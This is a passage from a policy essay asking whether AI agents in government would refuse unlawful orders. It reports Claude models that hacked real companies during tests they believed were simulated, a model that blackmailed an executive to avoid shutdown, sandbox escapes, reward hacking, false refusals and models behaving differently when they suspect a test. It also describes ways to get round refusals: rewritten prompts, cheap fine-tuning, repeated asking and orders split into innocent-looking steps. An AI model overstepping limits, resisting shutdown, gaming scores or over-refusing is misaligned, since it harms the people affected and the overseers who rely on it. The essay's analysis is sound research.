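An agent that predicted what courts would hold would, like them, defer to the executive's account of the facts. On 21 October 2025 it would probably have predicted that the Portland deployment would survive, and for a week it would have been right. But that prediction would have been a poor reason to send the troops, because judges defer on the assumption that people inside the executive have examined the facts properly. An agent working for the Pentagon is one of those insiders, so if it defers too, possibly nobody has checked the claim.

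Another reason the error in the Portland figure was discovered is that the government had an opponent in court, whose lawyers were preparing for trial and had good reason to count the officers. An agent that receives an order gets only the issuer's account of the facts.

### How far should a claim move an agent?

Real emergencies are rare, so an agent should start out doubtful that one exists. The more often the executive would claim an emergency when there is none, the less that claim should change the agent's mind.

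Let *p* be the probability of a real emergency before anyone has claimed one, and *f* the chance that the executive claims an emergency when there isn't one. If the executive always announces real emergencies, then after hearing the claim the agent should believe it with probability

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *f*).

As an illustration, suppose an executive would like to send troops into a city on 1,000 occasions, and there is a real emergency on 50 of them (*p* = 5%). On the other 950, the executive falsely claims an emergency 10% of the time (*f* = 10%), which makes 95 false claims. The agent hears 145 claims in all, and 50 are true, so it should give each claim about a 34% chance of being true. If the executive would always claim an emergency (*f* = 100%), the agent hears 1,000 claims and that chance is only 5%, the same as before it heard the claim.

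If the agent also has an independent source that confirms 90% of real emergencies and wrongly confirms 5% of false ones, the source will confirm 45 true claims and about five false ones out of the 145. A confirmation therefore raises the agent's belief that the emergency is real from 34% to 90%.

| Chance of a false claim when there is no emergency | Belief after the claim | If the source confirms it | If the source doesn't |
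|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | 90% | 5% |
| 50% | 10% | 65% | 1% |
| 100% | 5% | 49% | under 1% |

If AI agents obey whenever an order claims there is a rebellion, that claim becomes more useful, and a dishonest executive will make it more often. An agent that based its trust on an honest administration's record would therefore trust a dishonest successor too much.

The source also has to be independent of the officials who wrote the order. If it gets its numbers from them, it might confirm 90% of the false claims along with 90% of the true ones, and the agent would be back at 34%. For example, the Federal Protective Service would have been a bad source on how many of its own officers Portland needed.

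An agent that doubts the stated facts and refuses the order does harm when the emergency is real. Suppose failing to send troops in a real emergency does ten times as much harm as sending them needlessly. With *f* at 10%, obeying all 145 claims would cause 95 units of harm from needless deployments, while refusing them all would cause 500 from the 50 ignored emergencies. The agent should therefore obey, even though each claim is probably false. If *f* rises to 100%, obeying would cause 950 units of harm and refusing would still cause 500, so the agent should refuse.

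An agent that obeyed only the confirmed claims would do better than either in the 10% case, at about 55 units. But 50 of those units come from five real emergencies that the source missed. An administration would have good reason to be furious about those five, and an official who had refused in the same circumstances would struggle to explain it.

### Agents that thought they were in a simulation

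Recent incidents give some evidence of how capable agents behave when their instructions misdescribe the world. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests in July 2026 and found six in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machines and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that everything was a simulation and that they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding with the outside firm that built the tests. Nobody meant to deceive the models, but the information they received was just as false as if someone had.

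Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target in four of the runs and found a real company of the same name online. It took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data. Its written reasoning shows that it eventually recognised the system as real in all four runs, but it didn't stop in any of them. In two, it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise.

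Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public library that programmers download from. Early on it had reasoned that if this was the real internet, publishing the package would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then dismissed this concern because it didn't recognise the organisations vouching for the site's security certificates, which were genuine, and because it took the date on the machines, 2026, as proof that the setting was staged. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's stolen credentials to get further in.

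The third model, an internal research version, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later found that the machine belonged to a cloud account unrelated to the exercise, identified the target as real and stopped.

Anthropic attributes the incidents mainly to the faulty setup and less to the models' alignment. That is a reasonable reading, but the company is judging its own products and was still arranging an outside review by the evaluation group METR when it published. It also warns against concluding much from the newest model's better behaviour, since the incidents were accidents and not a controlled comparison. The models had their safety training but ran without the monitoring and filters that Anthropic puts on its public products. A hacking exercise is also an unusual setting, because it normally includes realistic targets that the models are supposed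 to attack.

Still, an executive could create the same situation on purpose. The appointee could have someone write in the IRS agent's system prompt that the case system is a training copy and its taxpayers are invented. The eight audit notices would then look like practice. The Mythos 5 run is the most worrying precedent because the model had identified the right ethical question and had real evidence, but used that evidence to support what it had been told. An agent that notices something wrong with its instructions may still explain it away.

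### Models that suspect a test

Agents can also mistake true facts for false ones, because developers so often test them on invented scenarios. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which was which. The best model did far better than chance, though not as well as people. Those models are more than a year old, and newer ones are probably better at it.

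In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic examined whether a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. They put Claude Opus 4 in charge of a fictional company's email, where it learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. They asked it to consider whether it was in a test before it acted. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in under 7% of those where it stated that it was a test. This doesn't prove that the belief caused the behaviour, since the model might have adopted whichever belief suited what it was about to do.

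AI agents behaved better when they suspected a test in the blackmail experiment, but worse when they suspected one in the hacking incidents. Both patterns are a problem for a government that wants to rely on agents to refuse unlawful orders. An agent might refuse only in tests, which is the performative compliance that Hernandez Delgado fears. Or it might decide that a real order to fire on a crowd is so outrageous that it must be a test, and obey because it believes nobody can get hurt.

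Real emergencies also tend to look implausible, so an agent trained to distrust dramatic claims would be hardest to convince when a city was really under attack.

### Ways to make false claims harder to use

Connecting the agent to outside data helps most where good records exist. Foreign banks report many American customers' accounts to the IRS, so the agent could compare the invented tip with those reports. Finding no match wouldn't clear the eight people, because people hiding money try to stay out of those reports. But eight tips arriving together, all about political opponents and none with a matching record, would justify asking a human investigator to look before anyone opened a case. In the Portland case, an agent could have read the city's police logs, as Immergut did.

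An executive can also put pressure on the sources an agent relies on. In March 2025 Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act, a 1798 law that requires a war or an invasion, against a Venezuelan gang that he said was acting at the direction of Venezuela's government. In April the National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments for the whole intelligence community, concluded that the government was probably not directing the gang. In May the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, dismissed the council's acting head and his deputy. Her office said it was ending the politicisation of intelligence. Whatever the reason, an agent that relied on the council would have depended on people the executive could remove. State governments, courts and foreign agencies are harder for the executive to pressure, though they may have interests of their own, as Oregon did in the dispute over Portland.

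A signed attestation would require a named official to state the facts in writing, under penalty of perjury, before the agent acts. This would answer part of Jackson's complaint about DeWitt. A digital signature can show who made a statement and that nobody has altered it since, but it can't show that the statement is true. The Portland declaration had an official's name on it and was still wrong. It helped that the declaration contained a number, which opponents could check. "We sent 115 officers" is much easier to disprove than "protests have overwhelmed federal officers", and an agent could require that kind of detail.

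Attestation also brings back a person who can refuse, as the attorney general and his deputy did in 2004 when asked to approve the surveillance programme. If every order to deploy troops needed a signature from someone who had seen the evidence, an executive with obedient AI agents would still need a person willing to sign. But one such person would be enough, as in 1973, when Robert Bork fired the Watergate special prosecutor after the attorney general and his deputy had refused. A president can also pardon a signer who lies.

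Delaying an order gives other people time to find errors in its stated facts. The lawyers in the Portland case challenged the figure of 115 officers 25 days after Hegseth's order. Eight audits could easily wait that long, but sending troops to stop a massacre or responding to a missile could not, so urgent orders need an exception. An executive who knows about the exception will describe more orders as urgent, so it has to depend on what the order does, not on how its author describes it.

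That is a good argument for dividing orders by whether anyone can undo them. On an unconfirmed report of rebellion, an agent could alert the Guard units, book the transport and draft the orders, but wait for confirmation before deploying the troops. If the report was true, they would have lost little time. In the prison, stopping the medicine could blind the man, while one more dose would probably do no harm. An agent in the pharmacy should keep supplying it until it had reached the doctor, who would have said the note was a forgery. This division works less well for the eight audits, which can only be partly undone. The IRS can close an audit, but it can't undo the publicity or the year the taxpayer spent worrying.

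Some limits don't depend on what the agent believes. A sealed network would have prevented all three of Anthropic's incidents, however badly the models misread their situation. Anthropic also thinks Claude probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the prompt had listed which systems were in scope. A tax agent is also safer if it can't open a case without a second office's approval, because the appointee would have to deceive that office too.

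## How reliably do AI agents refuse unlawful instructions?

An agent that knows the law and has the right facts can still obey an unlawful order (a missed refusal) or refuse a lawful one (a false refusal). A developer could eliminate missed refusals by making the agent refuse everything, or false refusals by making it obey everything. A high refusal rate for unlawful orders is therefore an achievement only if the agent also carries out nearly all the lawful orders it gets.

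Suppose the IRS agent receives 10,000 orders a year, 20 of them unlawful. It estimates the probability that each order is unlawful and refuses those above a threshold. With a low threshold, it might refuse 19 of the 20 unlawful orders along with 200 lawful ones, so more than nine in ten refusals would be mistakes, and staff would reasonably complain. Raising the threshold might cut the false refusals to 20, but the agent might then refuse only 14 of the unlawful orders. To reduce both errors at once, the developer has to make the model better at distinguishing lawful orders from unlawful ones.

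Anthropic's results show the trade going in both directions. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in cybersecurity tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones. Claude Opus 5.5 went the other way, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the test report that came out with the model. Of the models compared, it helped most often with legitimate security work and refused malicious requests least often. (Anthropic ran that test without the extra safeguards it puts on its public products.)

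Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, may be an exception. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2's filters blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing than Fable 5.1's. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, the company reduced false refusals without letting through more requests that should be blocked.

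### People and models told to cheat

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) provides the closest direct comparison between people and machines, from an experiment on cheating for small sums. In it, 390 people wrote instructions telling an agent how to report ten die rolls for them. They earned a cent for each point reported, so a report of ten sixes would earn them 60 cents whatever the dice had shown. The researchers gave the instructions to language models and to 975 human agents, whom they paid to comply.

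They then repeated the experiment with taxes. People earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then had to declare the income and pay a 35% tax on it, which went to the Red Cross. Full cheating now meant declaring nothing. Another 869 people acted as agents.

When told to be honest, people and models nearly always obeyed. When told to cheat fully, people complied about 25% to 40% of the time across the two experiments, even though refusing cost them money. Models complied about 95% of the time in the dice task and about 60% in the tax task. In the dice task, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied with 98% of these requests, and Llama 3.3 with 79%. The gap between people and models remained when each group received the instructions written for the other, so it was not simply the result of models getting blunter orders.

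Köbis and colleagues next tried adding warnings. One was a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity, another was a specific reminder that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and the strongest was a ban: "you are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances". They put each warning either in the system prompt or at the end of the user's message.

GPT-4 mostly refused to cheat after any of these warnings. In the dice task, the other three models still cheated most of the time unless the ban came at the end of the user's message. That position also worked best in the tax task, where even the milder warnings made most of the models predominantly honest when placed there. This is a problem for government use because the appointee writes the user's message, and an appointee who wants eight political audits is unlikely to end the message by forbidding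 them.

GPT-4 dates from 2023 and the other three models from 2024. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagships in November 2026 alone, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), so 95% is not a reliable estimate for current models. Newer models don't necessarily refuse more, since GPT-4, the oldest of the four, responded best to the warnings. The researchers suggest that developers may have put more emphasis on pleasing users when training later models.

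The human figures don't apply directly to officials either. The participants were online volunteers who risked a few cents and had no boss or career to protect. Real officials have more to lose by refusing, so they might comply more often. But they might also take an illegal audit more seriously than a false die roll, and so refuse more often. The experiment is better evidence that people and those models differ than of how often either would refuse a real order.

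### Tests closer to unlawful orders

In 2025, Mavi and colleagues gave language models unlawful military targeting orders and measured how often they refused. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes their study as one of the few published evaluations of language models against the law of war. The *Red Lines* researchers instead tracked the successive actions models chose as a simulated conflict developed, to capture the grey areas of a real war that a test of single, plainly illegal orders leaves out.

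*EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) tests ordinary legal compliance by giving agents harmless requests and checking whether they break European Union law while carrying them out. It concludes that current training does not make agents as legally reliable as they need to be. Nobody in the test orders the agent to break the law, so the test resembles the prison example, where the AI warden chose unlawful means by itself.

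*ScrapeBench* (2026), funded partly by the Hebrew University's Governance of AI Lab, tests whether agents respect websites that prohibit automated copying. Most of the agents copied from prohibited sites and refused only when the researchers put the site's rules in the prompt. Many agents looked up the rules on their own, but those that did were not consistently more likely to follow them. Some agents also refused to copy from sites that allowed it.

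A model that scores high on legal reasoning therefore still needs to be tested on how it acts. Website terms are a weak example of law, though, because breaking them is often at most a breach of contract. A model that ignores them might still refuse to violate the Constitution.

None of these tests puts an agent in a civilian government office and has a superior order it to break the law, and there may be no public test that does. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) examined published tests for AI agents and concluded that they don't meet the public sector's requirements. A useful test for the IRS would include the eight names, with and without an excuse, and many lawful audits that look suspicious. Until someone runs such a test, any figure for how often a current agent would open the eight audits is a guess.

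### What developers find in their own models

Developers test for misuse by the public, and some of those tests cover help an abusive government might want. Opus 5.5 did worse than Opus 5 in long conversations about tracking and surveillance and about influence operations (covert attempts to manipulate public opinion). It did better on biological weapons. It scored slightly lower than Opus 5 on election integrity, but the difference was within the margin of error. Opus 5 had produced fewer failed and borderline answers about elections than Opus 4.8.

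So refusal in these areas doesn't improve automatically from one model to the next. An agency that approved Opus 5 for surveillance work based on its test results would need to test again before moving to Opus 5.5.

An agent's score also depends partly on the grader. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi noted that the newest Claude models scored worse on some safety measures, but suspected that the model was often right and the scoring rules wrong. This would be a much bigger problem with political orders, because someone has to decide which orders the agent should have refused. The White House and its critics would give opposite answers about the boat strikes, for example.

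Anthropic also found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in its public chat service's system prompt than with no system prompt. Köbis and colleagues found a similar effect from their warnings, as did *ScrapeBench* from putting the rules in the prompt. Such reminders work at least some of the time, but a government agency can leave them out. The fair test of an agent that is supposed to restrain its own employer is therefore how it behaves without any reminder, and agents have usually done worst under that condition.

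Outside checks are still limited. Kumari notes in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that the companies that build the models still do much of the testing themselves. Those companies have good reasons to find dangerous failures before their customers do, but less reason to test whether a model would refuse an unlawful order from a government that buys their products.

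### Breaking limits without an order

Agents sometimes overstep their limits without being told to. Anthropic tests for this by placing models in a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) with deliberate gaps. It used more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping, so an honest model should usually have failed.

| Model | Scenarios in which it used credentials or files from outside the sandbox |
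|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

This is a large improvement, and Mythos 5.2 came out only about ten weeks after Mythos 5.1, which was released in September 2026. But Help Net Security also reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which share an underlying model, voiced suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being tested. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. Some of the improvement may come from models behaving better because they recognised a test.

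Differences between companies are wider still. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* summarises the startup Gray Swan's tests for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a gap in the scoring instead of doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time across 25 scenarios, and Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 did it 4.1% of the time. The rate was 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

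These tests measure how well a model keeps to limits when nobody is pushing it to break them. A government would also need to know whether the model refuses unlawful orders. A model might never leave its sandbox on its own initiative but do so promptly when a superior tells it to, or it might refuse that order but leave on its own initiative. O'Keefe and colleagues want an agent that avoids both kinds of lawbreaking, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the other.

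### How refusals hold up under pressure

Most refusal tests consist of one request and one answer, but an appointee who gets a refusal can argue, explain, claim authority or try again later. Kumari reports that Anthropic argued, in a paper published on 13 November 2026, that single-prompt tests, and refusal rates themselves, may not reveal how models behave in real use. A model may answer the first message properly but give in later, as the user gradually changes the context. The decline in Opus 5.5's results on surveillance appeared in tests with several messages.

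Evaluators also test whether people can deliberately get past models' safeguards. Anthropic said in September that it had found no critical-severity way around Opus 5.5's safeguards, though it temporarily kept a wider safety margin. Gray Swan tested a related weakness, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Across 15 attacks, the attacks succeeded 94.3% of the time against the most vulnerable model, from Nvidia, and 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon. An AI agent at the IRS would read letters from taxpayers all day, so this weakness matters even if every order from its superiors is lawful.

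The best current models are generally hard but not impossible to manipulate, and the weakest are easy to manipulate. An executive also has advantages that most attackers lack. The developer's filters may catch a member of the public who keeps trying to misuse a model, and that person may lose their account. But a government agency may run the model on its own computers, where nobody outside sees the attempts, and it can assign staff to the problem for months. Tests against outsiders therefore probably overestimate how reliably an agent would refuse unlawful instructions from its own employer.

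### Orders in pieces

An appointee can also avoid a refusal by splitting the order among several people so that none of them sees all of it. One person asks the IRS agent to match a list of names to taxpayer numbers. Another asks which of those taxpayers claimed unusually large deductions. A week later, a manager asks it to open audits on the returns with the largest deductions. Each request is ordinary office work, and the agent would object only if it knew that the list came from the White House and named the president's opponents.

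Dividing an unlawful task into steps that each look lawful also works on human officials. In early 1942 the US Census Bureau gave the Army counts of people of Japanese descent for small areas on the West Coast, in some places down to the city block. The Army used the counts to plan the removal that Fred Korematsu defied. Census staff routinely count people by area, so a clerk who added up one city's totals had no obviously unlawful order to refuse, and the soldiers who later carried out the removal had no part in the count.

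People have some protection against divided orders because they remember earlier requests and talk to colleagues. An official who matched the names might hear from a colleague that the same eight people were now under audit. An agent often starts each task with no memory of the one before. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, argues that effective agents need a lasting memory, because otherwise each call is a disconnected event. An agent with a full record of its work could be better than the clerks at spotting the connection, since it might have handled all three requests itself. Whether it has that record depends on how the agency sets it up.

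Memory alone is not enough, because the agent also has to work out what the pieces are for. Mirsky's model of justified disobedience is the guide dog, which refuses to cross when a car is coming. In the version for machines, which Mirsky developed with Peter Stone, the agent goes through five steps:

1. It keeps a standing objective, such as the safety of the person it guides.
2. It interprets the immediate instruction.
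3. It infers the plan behind the instruction.
4. It checks whether that plan conflicts with the standing objective.
5. If so, it proposes an alternative, asks a question or, if necessary, overrides the instruction.

The third step is the one that matters for divided orders. Mirsky imagines a guide robot whose handler asks for a turn that is safe in itself but leads towards a crossing the handler can't manage. The robot suggests another route before they get there. Similarly, an AI agent at the IRS might ask why someone wanted eight taxpayer numbers before it matched the names.

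This proposal is untested, and it would bring back the tradeoff between the two errors. An academic studying tax compliance might make the same first two requests as the appointee, so an agent that often suspected a hidden plan would refuse a good deal of honest work. An agent that rarely suspected one would miss most of the orders that had been split into separate requests.

An agent that refuses only the final step may also refuse too late. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) tests whether agents will look, without permission, for weaknesses in the live websites of organisations such as JFK Airport. The researchers never let the agents attack anything but still treat a detailed plan as dangerous, because a person or a less careful model could carry it out. By that standard, an agent that prepared eight complete audit files and then declined to open the cases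 would have done most of the appointee's work.

An order can also leave out the unlawful part. Before they turned to language models, Köbis and colleagues had 597 people either report die rolls themselves or delegate the job to a simple program. About 95% of those who reported for themselves were honest. Some of those who delegated set the program's goal on a dial running from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", which let them get it to cheat without asking it to. Only about 15% of them chose full accuracy.

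Superiors often give such orders. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) contains 40 scenarios built around them, nearly half in health care and drug trials. In one version of each scenario, the instruction demands a result, such as statistical significance in an analysis, that the agent may be unable to get honestly. In the other, the instruction only makes clear how much depends on the result. Neither version includes an instruction to falsify anything. An appointee could likewise tell the IRS agent that the eight audits have to produce penalties, without saying how.

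### Asking again

Even an agent that refuses almost every unlawful order is likely to comply eventually if someone can keep asking. If an agent refuses 99% of the time, and each answer is independent of the others, the chance that it refuses all of 100 requests is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance that it complies at least once is about 63%. In general, this chance is 1 − *r*ⁿ, where *r* is the refusal rate and *n* is the number of requests.

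| Refusal rate | Chance of at least one success in 10 requests | In 100 requests | In 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 99.99% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

O'Keefe and colleagues would require high-risk government agents to pass a certification before use. Hernandez Delgado describes this as meeting a defined threshold of legal alignment. If the threshold were a 99% refusal rate, an appointee who made 100 unlawful requests would have a better than even chance of getting at least one carried out. To keep that chance to 1%, the agent would have to refuse 99.99% of the time. Proving that it does would take tens of thousands of test orders that resemble real ones.

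However, the answers won't be fully independent. Suppose the agent always refuses half of all unlawful orders and refuses the other half 98% of the time. Its average refusal rate is still 99%, but if someone repeats a randomly chosen order 100 times, the chance that the agent complies at least once falls from 63% to about 43%. Variation in refusal rates between orders always lowers this chance, but not to zero, given the unstable legal answers that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found.

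On these numbers, people look much less reliable. If each official had a 30% chance of complying, which is within the range Köbis and colleagues found for cheating, an appointee who asked three of them would have a 66% chance of finding at least one who would comply. In 1973 and 2025, someone at the Justice Department signed after only a few rounds of refusals. But each official who refuses is another witness, and may warn the next one. However many times an agent refuses, there is no witness unless the system keeps a log that someone outside the appointee's control can read.

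Repetition also helps the appointee less when an unlawful project needs many separate acts than when it needs only one, such as sending a letter or deleting a file. If the agent refuses each of the eight audits 99% of the time, and the appointee asks once for each, the chance of getting all eight is one in ten quadrillion. If the appointee instead keeps asking until all eight are done, this would take about 800 requests on average and produce about 792 refusals, which would be hard to explain to an inspector who saw them.

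An appointee whose agent keeps refusing can look for a more willing one. In a supplementary experiment, Köbis and colleagues let people choose an agent after seeing the agents' past die-roll reports. Participants preferred the dishonest agents, and they were more likely to choose a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person.

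## What happens when an executive replaces or alters a model that refuses?

If an AI agent at the IRS refuses to do the eight audits the appointee wants, the people who run it can give it new instructions, retrain it or buy a different one, because it is software. A human tax official who refused, by contrast, would remember the request and might hire a lawyer.

### Ways round a refusing model

The easiest thing to try is a new system prompt. Within minutes, the appointee could have an IRS contractor delete any reminders about the law from the agent's standing instructions, or add a line stating that the attorney general has approved the audits. This may not overcome the model's training, but a failed attempt would waste little effort and few people would hear about it.

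The agency could also ask the supplier for a specialised version. National security agencies have used one called Claude Gov since March 2025. Judge Rita Lin compares it with the commercial Claude in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), her ruling for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The commercial Claude has safeguards that can sometimes intervene when they detect harmful use. Claude Gov has only a monitor, which records risk scores that Anthropic can't see and can't block anything. This change is sensible for analysts whose job is to read about weapons, but an agency that wanted fewer refusals for a worse reason would probably describe its request in much the same way.

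An agency that holds a copy of the model's weights can retrain it without asking anyone. In 2023 researchers led by Xiangyu Qi undid much of the safety training in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. That model is long obsolete, and a firmer tendency to refuse might take more work to remove. Suppliers can screen the training data customers send them, but not if the customer trains the model on its own machines.

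An executive can avoid that work by switching to a supplier whose model already complies. An executive who uses an openly available model doesn't need a supplier, since anyone can download the weights, run them privately and retrain them. The best of these models are usually less capable than the best commercial ones, but opening eight audits isn't a demanding task.

An executive can bypass a model that refuses without removing it. The IRS could keep a law-following agent for its ordinary work, show that agent to inspectors, and send the eight names to a different model.

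Finally, the government can put legal pressure on the supplier, either by ordering it to provide what the government wants or by shutting it out of public contracts.

The table compares these steps with dismissing an official. The times and costs are rough estimates.

| Step | Time | Cost to the executive | Who would probably notice | Main legal hurdles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss a protected official | A month or more, plus any appeal | Lost experience and a vacancy | The official, colleagues, an outside tribunal | The ban on punishing refusal; notice and appeal rights |
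| Dismiss an official in Schedule Policy/Career | Days | Lost experience and a vacancy | The official and colleagues | A complaint to the agency's own lawyers |
| Write a new system prompt | Minutes | Almost nothing | Staff who maintain the prompt | Few |
| Order a specialised version | Weeks or months | The supplier's price | Some of the supplier's staff | The supplier has to agree |
| Retrain the model | Hours or days | Small, if the agency has the weights | A few engineers | The supplier's licence |
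| Change supplier | Hours with existing access, months without | A new contract and rebuilt software | Both suppliers and the model's users | Procurement and security rules |
| Use an open model | Days or weeks | Computers and engineers | A few engineers | Security rules |
| Put legal pressure on the supplier | Days to threaten, months to litigate | Lawyers and bad publicity | Everyone | Limits in the statute, free speech, due process |

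The biggest difference between dismissing an official who refuses and replacing a model that refuses is legal. An agency breaks the law if it dismisses a protected tax official for refusing an unlawful order. No comparable statute seems to protect a model, so the agency could openly give "too many refusals" as its reason for replacing it.

Dismissing an official is in one way easier for the executive than replacing a model, because removing one person rarely disrupts a whole department. Replacing a model could, since an agency may have built a lot of software around it and thousands of staff may use it every day.

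### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Their contract terms were looser than the public's and allowed work such as offensive cyber operations. But the terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which broadly means an AI system killing without human control.

For a long time the Pentagon didn't object to Anthropic's restrictions on the use of Claude. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the two signed an agreement worth up to $200 million. In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made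 the demand general policy in a memorandum requiring "any lawful use" language in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He objected to mass surveillance partly because he thought AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". Anthropic was therefore asking for more than a law-following agent would provide, because such an agent wouldn't refuse lawful surveillance. Amodei also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

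Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that bars a company from sensitive military contracts. He warned that he might instead use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

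Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, because the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential. Civilian officials face no real equivalent to the threat of compulsion, because they can at least resign. Whether the act could force a company to retrain a model is untested.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies that relied on it, such as the Pentagon, had six months to do so. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

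On 3 March Hegseth signed formal determinations under two different procurement laws, and Pentagon staff had 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Michael had written the memo justifying the exclusion, in which he called Anthropic "hostile". On 4 March he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

Some civilian agencies were quicker. The government's personnel office blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury removed it within about a week. An Anthropic partner switched to a competitor's model for its contract with the Food and Drug Administration. An agency can cut off a model in hours, but replacing one throughout a large organisation seems to take much longer, judging by the Pentagon's six months. Even that is not slow compared with dismissing and replacing a few hundred skilled officials.

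Hegseth had told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that never raised such concerns. One of them, OpenAI, announced its own Pentagon deal as the talks with Anthropic collapsed. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater", but he was judging a competitor's contract and was not neutral. Because of the January memorandum, any supplier that has signed a new AI contract with the Pentagon since then has presumably accepted the "any lawful use" term.

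### Why the California court ruled for Anthropic

Anthropic sued on 9 March, filing in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. In California, Judge Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August.

One of the two laws, section 3252 of Title 10, protects sensitive military computer systems from the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert them. Lin read the law as covering covert acts, such as planting malicious code. Anthropic had bargained openly over a contract, and she found no reason to suspect that it was planning anything covert.

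Michael warned in a memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence that this was impossible, and the government didn't rebut it. Once the Pentagon has installed a Claude model, the company can't see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The government then argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future version before delivery. Lin replied that many software suppliers could do the same, and that the Pentagon tests every new version before approving it.

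She also found that Hegseth had skipped steps the law requires. Nothing in the record showed that he had considered milder measures. Pentagon regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time.

On free speech, Lin decided that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. The government answered that it had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, and would have done the same if the company had kept quiet. She gave several reasons for rejecting this:

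- The same restrictions had been in force for two years, and the Pentagon had not called them a security risk.
- Nobody in the government mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute was in the news.
- Government lawyers had argued that Anthropic might secretly alter its model whatever the contract said, which implied that accepting the term would not have saved it.

Lin also held that the government had denied Anthropic due process by acting without giving it notice or a chance to respond. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban military contractors from all dealings with the company.

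Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump's order exceeded his constitutional powers, and she called the Pentagon "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". Her ruling protects a supplier from punishment but doesn't stop the government from replacing the supplier's model.

### Why the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon

The other lawsuit went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which declined in April to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's AI supply during an active conflict.

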